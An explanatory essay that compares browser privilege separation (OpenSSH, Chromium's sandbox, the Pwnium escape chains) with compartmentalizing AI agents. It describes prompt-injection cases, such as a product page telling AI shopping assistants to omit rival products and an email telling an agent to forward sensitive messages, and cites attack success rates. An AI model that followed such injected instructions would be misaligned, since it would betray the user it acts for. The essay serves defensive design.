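# What browser privilege separation teaches about compartmentalizing AI agents

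## What browsers and AI agents each do with untrusted pages

Privilege separation divides a program into parts with different rights, called compartments, so that an attacker who exploits a flaw in the part handling untrusted input does not gain the rights of the whole program. Web browsers depend heavily on this technique because they download documents from strangers' servers and run the code in them on the user's machine. Since Google released Chrome in 2008, browsers have moved more and more of that work into compartments that can do little harm. AI agents that read web pages and then click, type or buy things for a user face a similar problem, but many still read and act in a single compartment, as older browsers did.

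Browsers and agents both take in hostile input while holding the user's authority. An attacker needs a bug in the browser's code to take it over, but can take over an agent with text alone if the model follows the instructions in it.

### Processes, privileges and exploits

A process is a running program and the memory the operating system has set aside for it. Hardware keeps each process inside its own memory. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes a simple version. A register in the processor holds the lowest address the current program may use and the number of locations it may use from there, and the hardware checks every memory reference against that range. Only a supervisor program, which runs with a "privileged" bit switched on, can change the register. Other programs can enter the supervisor only at planned points. Modern processors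 use a more elaborate form of the same arrangement, with the operating system as the supervisor.

A privilege is a process's right to do something outside its own memory, such as reading a file or opening a network connection. The operating system checks the process's request and grants or refuses it. On desktop computers, this check has traditionally depended on whose account the process runs under, so a program can open any file that the user who started it can open. This broad access works as long as the program does what its developers intended.

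An exploit is an input that makes a program do something its developers did not intend. The classic kind corrupts memory. In a buffer overflow, for example, a program copies input into a fixed-size space without checking its length, and the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, including values that determine which instructions the processor runs next. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier, 2024) describes the attacker sending a data string so long that it turns into computer commands. The attacker's code then runs with all of the process's privileges, which security researchers call arbitrary code execution. The operating system grants any request those privileges allow, because the request comes from a program the user started.

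Browsers had many of these bugs because they contain large, complicated parsers for pages, scripts and images. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) counted the vulnerabilities patched in three browsers in the year to July 2008. There were 19 in Internet Explorer, 60 in Firefox and 50 in Safari, and 54 of the 129 allowed arbitrary code execution. These counts can't be used to rank the browsers, because vendors report bugs differently (a single Firefox entry could cover 20 or 30 bugs). The other things an attacker needed were cheap. Barth and colleagues estimated that a domain name, a valid certificate and hosting cost about $5, and in an earlier study they had attracted a quarter of a million visitors for about $50.

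Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1 each ran as one protection domain, as the Mosaic browser had in 1993, so the code that parsed a stranger's page had the same rights as the code that saved files and stored passwords. In typical configurations of Firefox 3 and Safari 3.1, a working exploit gave the attacker the user's full privileges, which is enough to install malware, record what the user types into other programs, or copy financial records off the disk. On Windows Vista, Internet Explorer 7 had a "protected mode" that could stop the browser from writing to the user's files, but an attacker could still read those files and send them away. To limit such damage, Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, put page-handling code in a process with few rights and left files and passwords to another process.

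### Origins, sites and the same-origin policy

Browsers also have to protect web pages from one another, since a user may have a bank's page open in one tab and an attacker's page in the next. The same-origin policy forbids code from one origin to read or alter another origin's content. Under the standard definition, given in *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), two addresses share an origin if they have the same scheme (such as https), host and port.

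The URLs https://www.example.com and https://login.example.com have the same scheme and port (443, the default for https) but different hosts, so they are two origins, and a script on the first cannot read a page on the second. They still belong to the same site, a coarser unit made of the scheme and the registered domain, here https://example.com. The registered domain is not always the last two parts of the name. web.dev's *"Same-site" and "same-origin"* explains that browsers therefore need a public list of suffixes such as github.io, under which unrelated people each have their own name.

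An origin includes the scheme because otherwise someone who can tamper with an unencrypted http page could use it to attack the https page at the same host. The choice of host is less principled, and Barth calls the size of an origin partly a historical artifact. If a university lets students publish under https://example.edu/~student/, all the students' pages have to share one origin.

The policy also has deliberate gaps. A page may show images and run scripts from any origin, and it may send requests to other origins, though it generally may not read the responses. Blocking the requests would break ordinary hyperlinks. An imported script runs with the full authority of the page that imported it, so the site's operator has to trust the script's author.

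Those outgoing requests matter because of ambient authority, the rights a program can use merely because it runs as the user. After a login, a site gives the browser a cookie, a small token that the browser sends back with later requests as proof of the session. Browsers traditionally sent the cookie no matter which page caused the request, so one site could forge a user's action on another. Barth also finds ambient authority in the same-origin policy, because content gets its rights from its address. A script that an attacker slips into a page of medical records can read the records because it runs at that page's address, even if the attacker had no right to them before.

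### The agent loop

*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user. The agent is built around a language model, which only takes in text or images and produces text. Ordinary software around the model, usually called the harness, turns some of that text into actions.

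*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. Software converts the prompt into tokens, integers that each stand for an entry in the model's vocabulary. The model then generates more tokens, which form either a final answer or a tool call, a request that the harness do something. The harness carries out any tool call, appends the result to the prompt and runs the model again on the longer prompt. The loop ends when the model produces an answer without a tool call.

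When an agent uses the web, the result it gets is a page. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for letting its Claude models operate a desktop, lists 17 tools, including ones for taking a screenshot, clicking and typing. OpenAI's *Computer use* and Google's *Computer Use* describe much the same cycle, in which the model receives a picture of the screen and responds with a click or a keystroke. Other agents work from text derived from the page's markup. Their harness gives each element an identifier and the model names the one to click, as Iqbal (2026) describes in *What It Is, Not What It Says*.

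All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle in one call, counting both input and output. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one. A sentence the agent read at its third step is therefore still in the input at its thirtieth, unless the harness has condensed the conversation to save space.

The material in the prompt is labeled. Bolin lists four roles in decreasing order of priority (system, developer, user and assistant), and tool output is marked as such. These labels influence the model but don't constrain it. Nothing in a prompt corresponds to Saltzer and Schroeder's register, where hardware checks each reference and refuses the ones out of range. The instructions and the page reach the model as one stream of tokens. David C wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, for Britain's National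 Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, that there are no data and no instructions inside a language model, and that "there is only ever 'next token'".

Web pages make this worse because one page usually combines content from several parties. Iqbal cites measurements in which 92% of pages included third-party content. Among the top thousand sites, the median number of third parties was 66. A browser tracks many of the boundaries between these parties, but a screenshot or text version of the page omits them, so nothing marks an advertisement as coming from a different source than the shop's own checkout button.

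### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text in content an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction from the user. Suppose a user asks an agent to compare three garden hoses, and one seller's product page ends with a line asking AI shopping assistants to leave out the other two. If the model follows it, the user sees only that seller's hose. This attack doesn't run code or cause a parser to fail, and a human shopper who noticed the line would ignore it.

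Prompt injection is indirect when the hostile text sits in a page, a document or the output of a tool, and direct when a user types it into the system. The Frontier Model Forum notes that prompt injection is older than agents, but that agents make it more serious because a successful attack can now end in an action. In its example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions for the user's email agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them to the attacker.

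Schneier puts prompt injection in the same family as buffer overflows, since in both cases a computer mistakes data for commands. He compares them to the old telephone network, which carried control tones on the same line as voices, so people could make free calls by whistling. A new signalling system, which became standard in the 1980s, fixed this by carrying the commands on a separate channel. David C grants the resemblance but thinks it misleads people who know SQL injection, the attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. A database engine treats commands and data differently, and programmers can enforce that boundary with parameterised queries, which stop any input from becoming a command. A language model has no such boundary to enforce, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

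Anthropic trains its models to resist injections and runs classifiers on what tools return. Its documentation still warns that Claude sometimes follows commands found in content, even when they conflict with the user's instructions, and advises developers to keep the model away from sensitive data and actions. When Iqbal planted attacks in 1,091 real web pages, 73.1% got through a conventional planner. An attacker can reword an injection that stops working, whereas someone attacking a browser must find a new bug once the old one is patched.

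Existing web defences do little to stop prompt injection. Sites strip executable markup from comments and reviews, but a plain English sentence contains none, so it gets through. That sentence would be harmless in an ordinary browser, which limits what content can do based on its type and origin. A heading cannot send a request to a bank, for example, but an agent that reads the heading can be led to send one with the user's logged-in session attached. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) conclude in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* that where an agent can see across origins, the policy is only as strong as the agent's resistance to injection, and they found several products where this is the case.

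The two research traditions start from similar assumptions. Barth and colleagues assume that the attacker has a working exploit for an unpatched bug, and ask what the attacker could reach from there. Iqbal asks the same question, but assumes that the attacker can get the model to follow any instruction it reads. Browser privilege separation never depended on bug-free parsers, which is the main reason to think some of it might carry over to models that nobody can make immune to malicious instructions.

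### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Two older ideas bear on how much an attacker gains. The first is least privilege, one of eight design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder. It says that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when somebody misuses a privilege. It also gives a reason for choosing where to put barriers within a system. Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to the military's need-to-know rule, and they offer all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules.

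Browsers in 2007 gave their components far more access than they needed. An image decoder only needs to turn bytes into pixels, yet it ran with permission to open the user's tax returns. An AI agent that summarises a page while logged in to the user's email and shopping accounts also has more access than its task requires.

The second idea comes from Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the staff gave the compiler permission to write files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

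The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. The problem, Hardy explains, was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission over the directory, and could not specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare first added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, tokens that each identify a file and carry the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write to the file.

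An agent that acts on a page's text with the user's sessions is this kind of deputy, and it is harder to fix. Hardy's compiler received the file name through a known route, so a programmer could attach the right authority to it. In an agent's prompt, the user's instructions and the page's text are mixed before the model chooses an action. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and recommends using ordinary code to limit what the system can do. One simple rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of whoever wrote the material it is processing. A model reading a stranger's email would then lose access to any tool the user would not give a stranger.

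## How browsers split page rendering from privileged action

### The OpenSSH precedent

Chromium's developers compared their design to one already used in OpenSSH, a program that lets people log in to a computer over a network. OpenSSH used to start a process on the server for each connection. That process kept superuser rights, meaning full control of the machine, for as long as the connection lasted, because it had to check passwords, sign with the server's private key and set up a terminal for the user. It also parsed data from clients that had not yet logged in, so a parsing bug could give an attacker full control of the machine before any login.

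Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003), in *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, split that process in two. The privileged half, the monitor, starts a child process and then waits. The child switches to a user ID that nothing else uses and takes an empty directory as the root of its file system, so it can't open any of the machine's files. It handles all the network traffic. When it needs a privileged operation, it sends a request to the monitor, which checks it before acting.

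The monitor returns results to the child without giving it the means to produce them. For example, the child can request a signature but never receives the server's private key. The monitor also tracks the stage of the login. At first it accepts only two kinds of request, both needed to exchange encryption keys. After that, the child can only request a check that a user name is valid, and only then can it submit a password. If the child sends a request that doesn't belong to the current stage, the monitor shuts down.

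The split took little rewriting. Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000, after which two thirds of the code, including libraries, ran without privilege. They estimate that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra rights, which assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Actual flaws are better evidence. One was in code that processes network packets, and another was in a compression library, where no audit of OpenSSH itself would have caught it. A third, in a login routine, was found only after the separation was in place. Each could have given a remote attacker superuser rights without a login, but separation contained them all.

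Browsers are harder to divide than SSH servers. An SSH login soon either fails or leaves the child process with the rights of a known user, but a web page remains untrusted for as long as its tab is open, while it runs code, draws on the screen and fetches more content. A browser also has to move images of whole pages between processes, whereas the SSH monitor and its child exchange so little data that separating them hardly changed login times.

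### What Chromium set out to protect

Barth and colleagues wanted to keep an attacker who controlled the renderer from installing lasting malware, logging keystrokes in other programs or reading the disk. They left several other attacks out of scope. The attacker could still redraw an honest site's window to trick the user, or fetch pages from servers behind a company's firewall. The attacker could also act as any web site, and so obtain every site's cookies and read every password saved in the browser. Keeping the password database in the browser process didn't prevent this, because the browser process trusted each renderer to act for any site and couldn't tell which site's page had made a request.

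These limits follow from two design decisions. The first was to keep existing web sites working unchanged, including webmail sites that let users attach files. The second was to treat the renderer as a black box that takes in unparsed HTML and puts out bitmaps (grids of coloured pixels). Only the renderer enforced the same-origin policy, which kept the browser process's checks simple but coarse. For example, when a user chose a file to upload, the browser process gave the whole renderer access to it, even if only one origin needed it.

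### Which tasks went where

The table gives the main assignments and the reasons behind them.

| Task | Where it ran | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing HTML, CSS and XML; decoding images | Renderer | Complex code with a history of vulnerabilities |
| Running JavaScript; regular expressions | Renderer | Frequent source of bugs; regular expressions also need speed |
| Cookie, history and password databases | Browser process | They need the disk |
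| Network connections, encryption, disk cache | Browser process | They need the network or the disk |
| Windows, location bar, clipboard, downloads | Browser process | They act for the user |
| Parsing URLs | Both | URLs turn up everywhere in a browser |
| Plug-ins such as Flash | Separate processes, no sandbox | Existing plug-ins expected the user's full rights |

Some tasks were split between the browser process and the renderer for historical reasons. For example, the browser process displayed JavaScript's alert boxes, while the renderer drew drop-down menus. The browser process, which was the trusted part, was not small. It had about 700,000 lines of code, compared with about a million in the renderer.

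Site icons show how the split worked in practice. The icon is the small picture that the browser displays beside a site's name, so it belongs to the browser's own interface and the browser process has to put it on the screen. But the file comes from the site, and image decoders have often had exploitable bugs. Chromium therefore handled it in four steps:

1. The browser process downloads the icon file but does not decode it.
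2. It sends the undecoded bytes to a renderer.
3. The renderer decodes them inside its sandbox and sends back an uncompressed bitmap.
4. The browser process copies the bitmap to the screen.

If the file contains an exploit for the decoder, the attacker gains control of the renderer and can return any bitmap. The browser process only copies the pixels, which leaves little to exploit. But it doesn't check what the pixels show, so a malicious site could still display a copy of its competitor's icon.

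The network code was an exception to this pattern. The browser process itself parsed the headers of web responses and decompressed their contents, although both could have come from an attacker's server. Moving that work into the renderer would have complicated the network code and slowed it down.

Chromium's sandbox did not cover plug-ins by default. Reis and Gribble (2009) explain in *Isolating Web Programs in Modern Browser Architectures* that many plug-ins needed rights that the sandbox removed, and that a plug-in loaded into a renderer could crash the pages there. Flash, for example, used the microphone and camera, and it wrote to the disk to update itself. Chromium ran each type of plug-in in its own process with the user's full rights, so the sandbox did not contain an attacker with a working Flash exploit. An experimental option ran plug-ins inside the sandbox, but it could break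 them.

Chromium created roughly one renderer for each tab, mainly so that a crash in one page wouldn't crash the others. Reis and Gribble note that Chromium usually created no more than 20 renderers and then reused them. A page embedded in a frame also shared its parent page's process, even if it came from a different site. Chrome ended that sharing on desktop years later with Site Isolation.

### What the sandbox removed on Windows

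The first version of Chrome ran only on Windows, and its sandbox relied on access checks that Windows already made. Every Windows process carries an access token, which Chromium's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) compares to an ID card. The token records who owns the process, which groups the owner belongs to and what privileges the process has. Files and many other resources carry a list of who may use them and how. When a process tries to open such a resource, Windows compares the token with the list.

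Chromium removed the privileges from the renderer's token, disabled its groups and then converted it to a restricted token. For a restricted token, Windows runs each access check twice, the second time against a separate list of groups, and grants access only if both checks succeed. Chromium's second list contained only a null user to whom nobody grants permissions, so the second check failed for almost every file on the machine.

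The screen, keyboard and mouse have no access lists, so Windows doesn't check whether a process may use them. Chromium used two other Windows features to protect them. It placed the renderer in a job object, a set of limits on a group of processes, which kept it away from the clipboard and other programs' windows and restricted its ability to start new processes. Chromium also ran the renderer on a separate desktop, as Windows does with its login screen, so that code in the renderer couldn't watch the user's screen or record keystrokes.

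The developers published the gaps they knew about:

- The FAT32 file system, common on USB sticks, has no access lists, so a compromised renderer could read and change everything on such a stick.
- Some other companies' programs created files or settings that were open to everyone, and the sandbox couldn't protect most of them.
- On Windows XP, a renderer could in theory have opened a network connection by itself, because the low-level calls seemed to make no access check. Barth and colleagues tried to build a demonstration and failed.

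A flaw in Windows itself would also defeat the sandbox, and attackers later used such flaws to escape from it.

### What a renderer could ask for

A renderer in this sandbox could do almost nothing outside its own memory except send requests to the browser process. What a compromised renderer could do therefore depended on which requests the browser process would carry out.

To draw a page, the renderer painted an off-screen bitmap, and the browser process copied it into the part of the window reserved for page content. This stopped a renderer from painting a false address over the location bar. The first beta did not fully prevent this, because its interface for drop-down menus let a renderer draw anywhere on the screen. Keystrokes went first to the browser process, which passed them on only if the user had clicked into the page. Under X Windows, the usual display system on Linux at the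 time, any program that could open a window could also monitor everything the user typed.

The browser process saved downloads in one designated folder and rejected file names with a special meaning to Windows. For uploads, it showed the file picker itself and gave the renderer only the files the user chose. It fetched any ordinary web address a renderer requested, but rejected most renderers' requests for addresses beginning with "file", because such requests would have let an attacker read the disk through the browser process. If the user opened a page stored on the disk, Chromium gave that page its own renderer.

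These rules depended on the kind of request and on what the user had done. The browser process didn't have to interpret the page behind a request, so the checks could stay simple.

### The vulnerability study

To estimate how much the design would help, Barth and colleagues worked out which of Chromium's processes would have contained each of the 129 flaws they had counted in other browsers.

| | Renderer | Browser process | Unclassified | Total |
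|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 87 | 33 | 9 | 129 |
| Flaws allowing arbitrary code execution | 38 | 11 | 5 | 54 |

About two thirds of all the flaws were in the renderer's part of the code. Of the 54 flaws that let an attacker run code, 38 (70%) would have left the attacker inside the sandbox. The design wouldn't have stopped most of the other 49 renderer flaws, because they didn't involve the user's files. One Firefox flaw, for example, revealed the address of the previous page.

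Of the 11 code-execution flaws the study found in the browser process, eight came from poor checking of values that the browser passed to the operating system. In one, the browser failed to clean up the text of a link meant for another program before giving it to Windows. More sandboxing would probably not have helped, because some part of the browser must still have the right to make that call. Barth and colleagues concluded that their division already provided most of the benefit available from sandboxing.

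The 70% figure comes from Chromium's own developers, who classified other browsers' bugs by where they would fall in Chromium's design. It assumes that the sandbox holds, and it leaves out most plug-in flaws. *Secure web browsing with the OP web browser* (Grier, Tang and King) cites a Symantec report that counted 301 vulnerabilities in plug-ins over a year, against 205 in four browser families. Since Chromium ran plug-ins outside the sandbox, the share of real attacks the sandbox could contain in 2008 was probably well below 70%.

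### The XML case

A bug that Chromium's developers hadn't known about also tested the design. An XML document can contain external entities, which are placeholders that a parser replaces with the content at a given address. If a browser doesn't check the address first, an attacker's page can name a file on the user's disk or a page at the user's bank, then use a script to read the contents.

The developers learned that their renderer had this flaw after they had built the sandbox but before the first beta. The renderer used a common XML library that didn't apply the same-origin policy to external entities, so it passed the requests to the browser process. In the developers' test attack, the browser process refused requests for files on the disk, as it would from any renderer. But when the placeholder named another web site, the browser process fetched the page and the attacker's script could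 read it.

The files were safe because a renderer normally has no reason to request them. Renderers routinely send requests to other sites, though, and the browser process couldn't distinguish an image request from an entity request. Blocking both would have broken much of the web, so the developers fixed the flaw in the renderer instead.

In this case, the renderer was running its normal code, not an attacker's, and requested what a document specified. That is closer to prompt injection than a buffer overflow is. The boundary still protected the files because the browser process applied its rule regardless of why the renderer made the request.

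### Research browsers that isolated more

Several research groups had also tried to protect web sites from one another, but most had trouble with existing pages, because isolating every page breaks sites whose pages work together. Reis and Gribble give the examples of a mapping site where one page controls a map in a separate frame, and a booking form that opens a calendar in a new window, which then fills in the date.

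The DarpaBrowser, whose security review dates from 2002, gave its renderer capabilities, tokens of the kind Hardy had recommended for the Tymshare compiler. The renderer could go only to the addresses in a page's links. The designers wanted even a compromised renderer to show an honest site without leaking any of the site's information. But many sites use scripts to move to a new address, and Barth and colleagues report that these sites didn't work in the DarpaBrowser. SubOS, from 2001, separated pages with different URLs and was also incompatible with many sites.

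Cox, Gribble and Levy's Tahoma (2006) ran each web application, such as an online bank, in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. A site's operator had to publish a list of the addresses that made up the application, and the user had to approve each site. Cookies and saved passwords stayed inside the virtual machine, so the trusted code outside did little more than combine the virtual machines' displays on the screen and filter network traffic. Uploading a file took two rounds of authorization, and web applications had difficulty exchanging messages. If a user approved a malicious site, the site could use its virtual machine to send spam or read documents behind a company's firewall.

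The OP browser, published the year Chrome was released, also divided the trusted side into components with different permissions. Its page processes could access neither the disk nor the network. One component could use the network but not files, another stored cookies and had limited file access, and the user interface could access files but not the network. They all communicated through a kernel of only 1,221 lines, which checked and logged every message. A compromised network component in OP couldn't read the user's documents, whereas Chromium's network code ran in a process with the user's full rights.

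Barth and colleagues say that OP couldn't run Gmail because it lacked uploads, downloads and scripting between frames. But Grier and colleagues call it compatible with the web pages of the time and describe how its interface handles uploads and downloads. One of them used it for several weeks and opened more than 1,000 pages, so it evidently worked on much of the web. Barth and colleagues tested Chromium more systematically, with 10,115 compatibility tests, of which it passed 99%, and visits to the 500 most popular sites.

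Barth and colleagues also point out a weakness in OP's isolation. If an honest site includes an image from an attacker's server, OP decodes the image in the honest site's process, so an exploit in the image takes over that site's page. They also object that a compromised page could use X Windows to record everything the user types, but this is harder to reconcile with the OP paper, in which each page has its own display server.

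Gazelle, another research browser of the period, put different origins in different processes and controlled how they interacted. It too had difficulty with plug-ins and communication between pages. Chromium's developers thought a browser could protect users only if it worked with their favourite sites, so they left site isolation for later.

### The Rule of 2

Grier and colleagues first wrote OP's page renderer in Java, a memory-safe language that normally prevents the buffer overflows behind many exploits. That renderer couldn't display even simple pages correctly, so they replaced it with an existing one in C++, which is not memory-safe. A sandbox and a safe language both limit what a parsing bug can do, and Chromium's developers later combined them in a single rule.

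Chromium's *The Rule Of 2* tells developers to combine no more than two of untrustworthy input, an unsafe language and high privilege in their code. Willison, in *Chromium Docs*, dates the rule to 2019. Input is untrustworthy if it comes from an unverified source or has a format complicated enough for a parser to get wrong. C and C++ are unsafe languages. A process has high privilege if it runs with a user's rights, as the browser process does. The 2008 renderer satisfies the rule because it read strangers' pages in C++ but had few rights, while the network code in the 2008 browser process breaks it by combining all three.

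When code processes untrusted input, is written in an unsafe language, and runs with high privileges, its developer must remove one of these three risks. The simplest way is often to run the code in a sandbox. Another is to rewrite it in a safe language, as Chromium did when it replaced its parser for JSON, a common data format, with one written in Rust. Code may also handle complex data with full privileges if cryptography proves the data came from a trusted company, such as Google.

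The remaining option is to convert the input to a much simpler format before it reaches privileged code, as Chromium did with site icons in 2008. The rule's example is a PNG image, which a sandboxed process turns into a bitmap. Privileged code still has to unpack the message that carries the bitmap, and Chromium does this in C++ for speed. The developers accept that risk because the unpacking code is small and they can test it with large numbers of malformed messages.

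Conversion makes data safe to parse, but the data may still be false or harmful. The rule comes with a warning that a correctly formatted file path can still point outside the folder it is supposed to stay in. The eight browser-process flaws in the 2008 study were similar, in that the code worked as written but accepted a value it should have rejected. The rule is mainly about memory corruption and would not have prevented them.

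Later evidence suggests that the 2008 study dismissed further sandboxing too quickly. By March 2019, all but about 5 of the 130 critical bugs on Chromium's public list were obviously memory corruption, which sandboxes and safe languages can contain. The study's eight-in-eleven figure came from a small sample of flaws in other browsers and did not predict the kinds of flaws found in Chromium.

Chromium has since divided the browser process further. *Security for Agents*, Chromium's guide for AI agents that search its code for bugs, lists separate processes for the network and graphics. It says that every process except the browser process now has a sandbox, though the network and graphics sandboxes are weaker than the renderers'. But *The Rule Of 2* says that the network process on Windows still runs without a sandbox by default. Another Chromium security document calls the network code a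 "large, soft target". Giving each site its own network process would limit the damage from an attack but greatly increase the number of processes. The same document says that the Rule of 2 keeps developers from shipping some features.

Willison likens the rule to his "lethal trifecta" for AI agents, the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Chromium's developers have also applied it to models built into the browser. Chromium's *Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome* tells them to assume that an attacker who controls any of a model's input controls all of its output, so a model's summary of a hostile page is as untrustworthy as the page. Developers therefore can't use a model to clean up untrusted data the way a renderer does by turning a PNG into a bitmap. They have to parse the model's output in a sandbox or restrict it to a simple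 type, such as a list of numbers.

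## How attackers got past browser compartments

An attacker who has taken over a renderer still has to get out of its sandbox. According to Chromium's guide for bug-hunting AI agents, the usual ways are to exploit another process that accepts the renderer's messages or a part of the operating system that the renderer can still reach from inside the sandbox. Some published attacks instead went through a plug-in, a cloud drive, an extension or one of the browser's own pages, which already had the rights the attacker wanted.

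### Messages between processes

In March 2012, Google ran Pwnium, a contest that paid researchers for working attacks on Chrome. Two entries won, and Google blocked both within 24 hours. Chromium Blog's *A Tale of Two Pwnies (Part 1)* (2012) describes how one winning entry, by a researcher known as Pinkie Pie, used six flaws.

The chain began with a bug in Chrome's feature for loading pages in advance. The bug let an ordinary web page run a type of plug-in that Chrome reserved for installed apps and extensions. The plug-in's sandbox was even stricter than a renderer's, but the plug-in could send drawing commands to the graphics process. Pinkie Pie took over that process through a memory bug in the code that read the commands.

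The graphics process had a looser sandbox, which let it connect to the channels that carry Chrome's internal messages. Just after Chrome started a new renderer, the graphics process could briefly connect to that renderer's channel before the renderer did and impersonate it. Impersonating an ordinary renderer would have gained the attacker little, but Chrome gives extra rights to a few renderers that display its own pages, such as settings. Another bug let web content make Chrome open one of these.

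Pinkie Pie chose the extension manager. The browser process then accepted two requests it should have refused. One specified where to load an extension from, which only the browser process should decide, and the other installed a plug-in without asking the user. That plug-in ran outside the sandbox with the user's full rights.

Only one of the six flaws corrupted memory; the other five were mistakes about which code could make which requests. The browser process granted permissions based partly on the channel a request arrived on, so an attacker who gained access to a privileged channel also gained its permissions.

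Chromium's processes now exchange messages through a system called Mojo, which can also pass open files and some other objects from one process to another. On Windows, a process refers to such an object by a number called a handle. Handles work somewhat like the capabilities that Hardy recommended, because a process that holds one can use the object without having its own identity checked again. A privileged process therefore has to limit which handles it passes to other processes.

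Attackers exploited a mistake of this kind in 2025. *Operation ForumTroll*, a report by the security company Kaspersky, describes emails sent that March to media outlets, educational institutions and government organisations in Russia. The emails posed as invitations from the organisers of a scientific forum, and clicking the link in Chrome was enough to infect the computer. Kaspersky recovered the exploit that escaped the sandbox and found that it used a logical error in how Chrome's sandbox interacted with Windows, without doing anything obviously forbidden.

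Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori* traces the error to pseudo-handles, fixed values that mean something like "this process" and so refer to a different thing when another process uses them. The error let the attackers run code in the browser process. Firefox's developers then checked their own browser and found a related flaw, CVE-2025-2857. Hardy's compiler had a similar problem, since it received a name from one party and used it with the authority of another.

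Google fixed the Chrome flaw on March 25. Four weeks later, a researcher known as Micky reported another one in Mojo. SecurityWeek's *Chrome Sandbox Escape Earns Researcher $250,000* reports that Google patched it in mid-May and paid the highest reward in its bounty programme. Google's public records, MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) and *CVE-2025-4609* (2025), attribute both flaws to an incorrect handle in Mojo on Windows. Chrome 134.0.6998.177 fixed the first and Chrome 136.0.7103.113 fixed the second. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the first to its list of exploited flaws within two days, while OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4609* (2025) records no exploitation of the second.

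In *Responding to an ITW Chrome Sandbox Escape (Twice!)*, Gough, who works on Chrome's security, attributes both sandbox escapes to logic bugs. In a logic bug, the code runs as written, but its programmers got the rules wrong. Gough expects only logic bugs to remain once Chrome's developers have fixed the memory bugs. The Rule of 2 offers little protection against logic bugs.

### The browser's own pages

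The other Pwnium winner, Sergey Glazunov, escaped without corrupting any memory. Chromium builds some features, such as the list of downloads, as web pages with internal addresses. Scripts on these pages can call privileged functions that scripts on ordinary sites can't. Chromium Blog's *A Tale Of Two Pwnies (Part 2)* (2012) explains how Glazunov got from an ordinary page to the downloads page.

Glazunov started with two bugs that together let a script run in a page from another origin. Chromium kept ordinary pages separate from its internal ones, and most internal pages had a second defence that would have blocked the script. But one internal error page lacked that defence, and a web page could make the error page appear in a frame.

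The error page had no special rights. Chromium gave a process such rights only when the browser process detected a whole tab navigating to an internal address. Glazunov combined several more bugs to make the browser process treat a navigation that way, and then moved to the downloads page. The attack used that page's functions for saving and opening files to save a malicious file to the disk and start a program that loaded it.

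The sandbox worked as intended throughout. The requests that reached the disk came from a page that was allowed to make them, and the browser process could not detect that an attacker had written the script. Google then fixed the bugs and made internal pages harder to abuse.

Both winners' exploits included the same bug, which let web content open a privileged page. This overlap matters when estimating how hard an escape is, because two people working separately would be unlikely to find the same flaw for the same contest if flaws in the boundary were rare and well hidden.

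### Parts outside the sandbox

The last step of Pinkie Pie's attack used a plug-in because Chrome still ran many plug-ins outside the sandbox, as it had in 2008. The attack showed that this exception endangered even users without a vulnerable plug-in, since an attacker could install one. Google later put Flash in a sandbox, and in 2015 it removed support for the old kind of plug-in.

The graphics process has a weaker sandbox, so it remains a useful intermediate target for attackers. Calif's *Journey to Root, Episode I* describes an exploit chain, built in 2026, that uses five flaws to get from Chrome's JavaScript engine to the graphics process. The chain took three months of part-time work and earned $117,000 in bounties.

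A partly sandboxed process can help an attacker who has compromised a renderer, because it is easier to reach than the browser process and has more rights than the renderer. *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Google now pays $4,000 for certain crashes and memory reads in the browser, graphics and network processes, twice the base reward for a memory bug.

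### Services that copy files to the disk

The 2008 design protected the user's disk but relied on the renderer to keep web sites apart. That made sense as long as a web account and the disk were separate. Jia, Chua, Hu and colleagues (2016), in *The "Web/Local" Boundary Is Fuzzy*, pointed out that services such as Dropbox and Google Drive had connected the two. These services sync a folder on the user's computer with an online account, so a file added to the account soon appears on the disk.

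The attack uses a memory bug in the renderer to change the data the renderer relies on to enforce the same-origin policy. A script on the attacker's page can then act in the user's cloud storage account and add a file. The service's sync program, which runs outside the browser with the user's rights, copies the file to the user's disk.

The attacker stays inside the sandbox. The browser process receives only a web site request of the kind renderers make all the time, and the program that writes the file is doing what the user installed it to do. Jia and colleagues used the same approach to install unwanted applications and misuse the system's sensors. Their attacks changed only data and added no code, so they also got past defences meant to stop an attacker from hijacking a program's instructions.

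Jia and colleagues concluded that a browser can't reliably protect the local system if it doesn't also protect web sites from one another. Barth and colleagues had left site isolation for later, and by 2016 the lack of it also exposed part of the disk. An AI agent that can only use a browser tab can expose part of the disk in the same way if the user is logged in to a cloud drive in that browser.

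### Extensions

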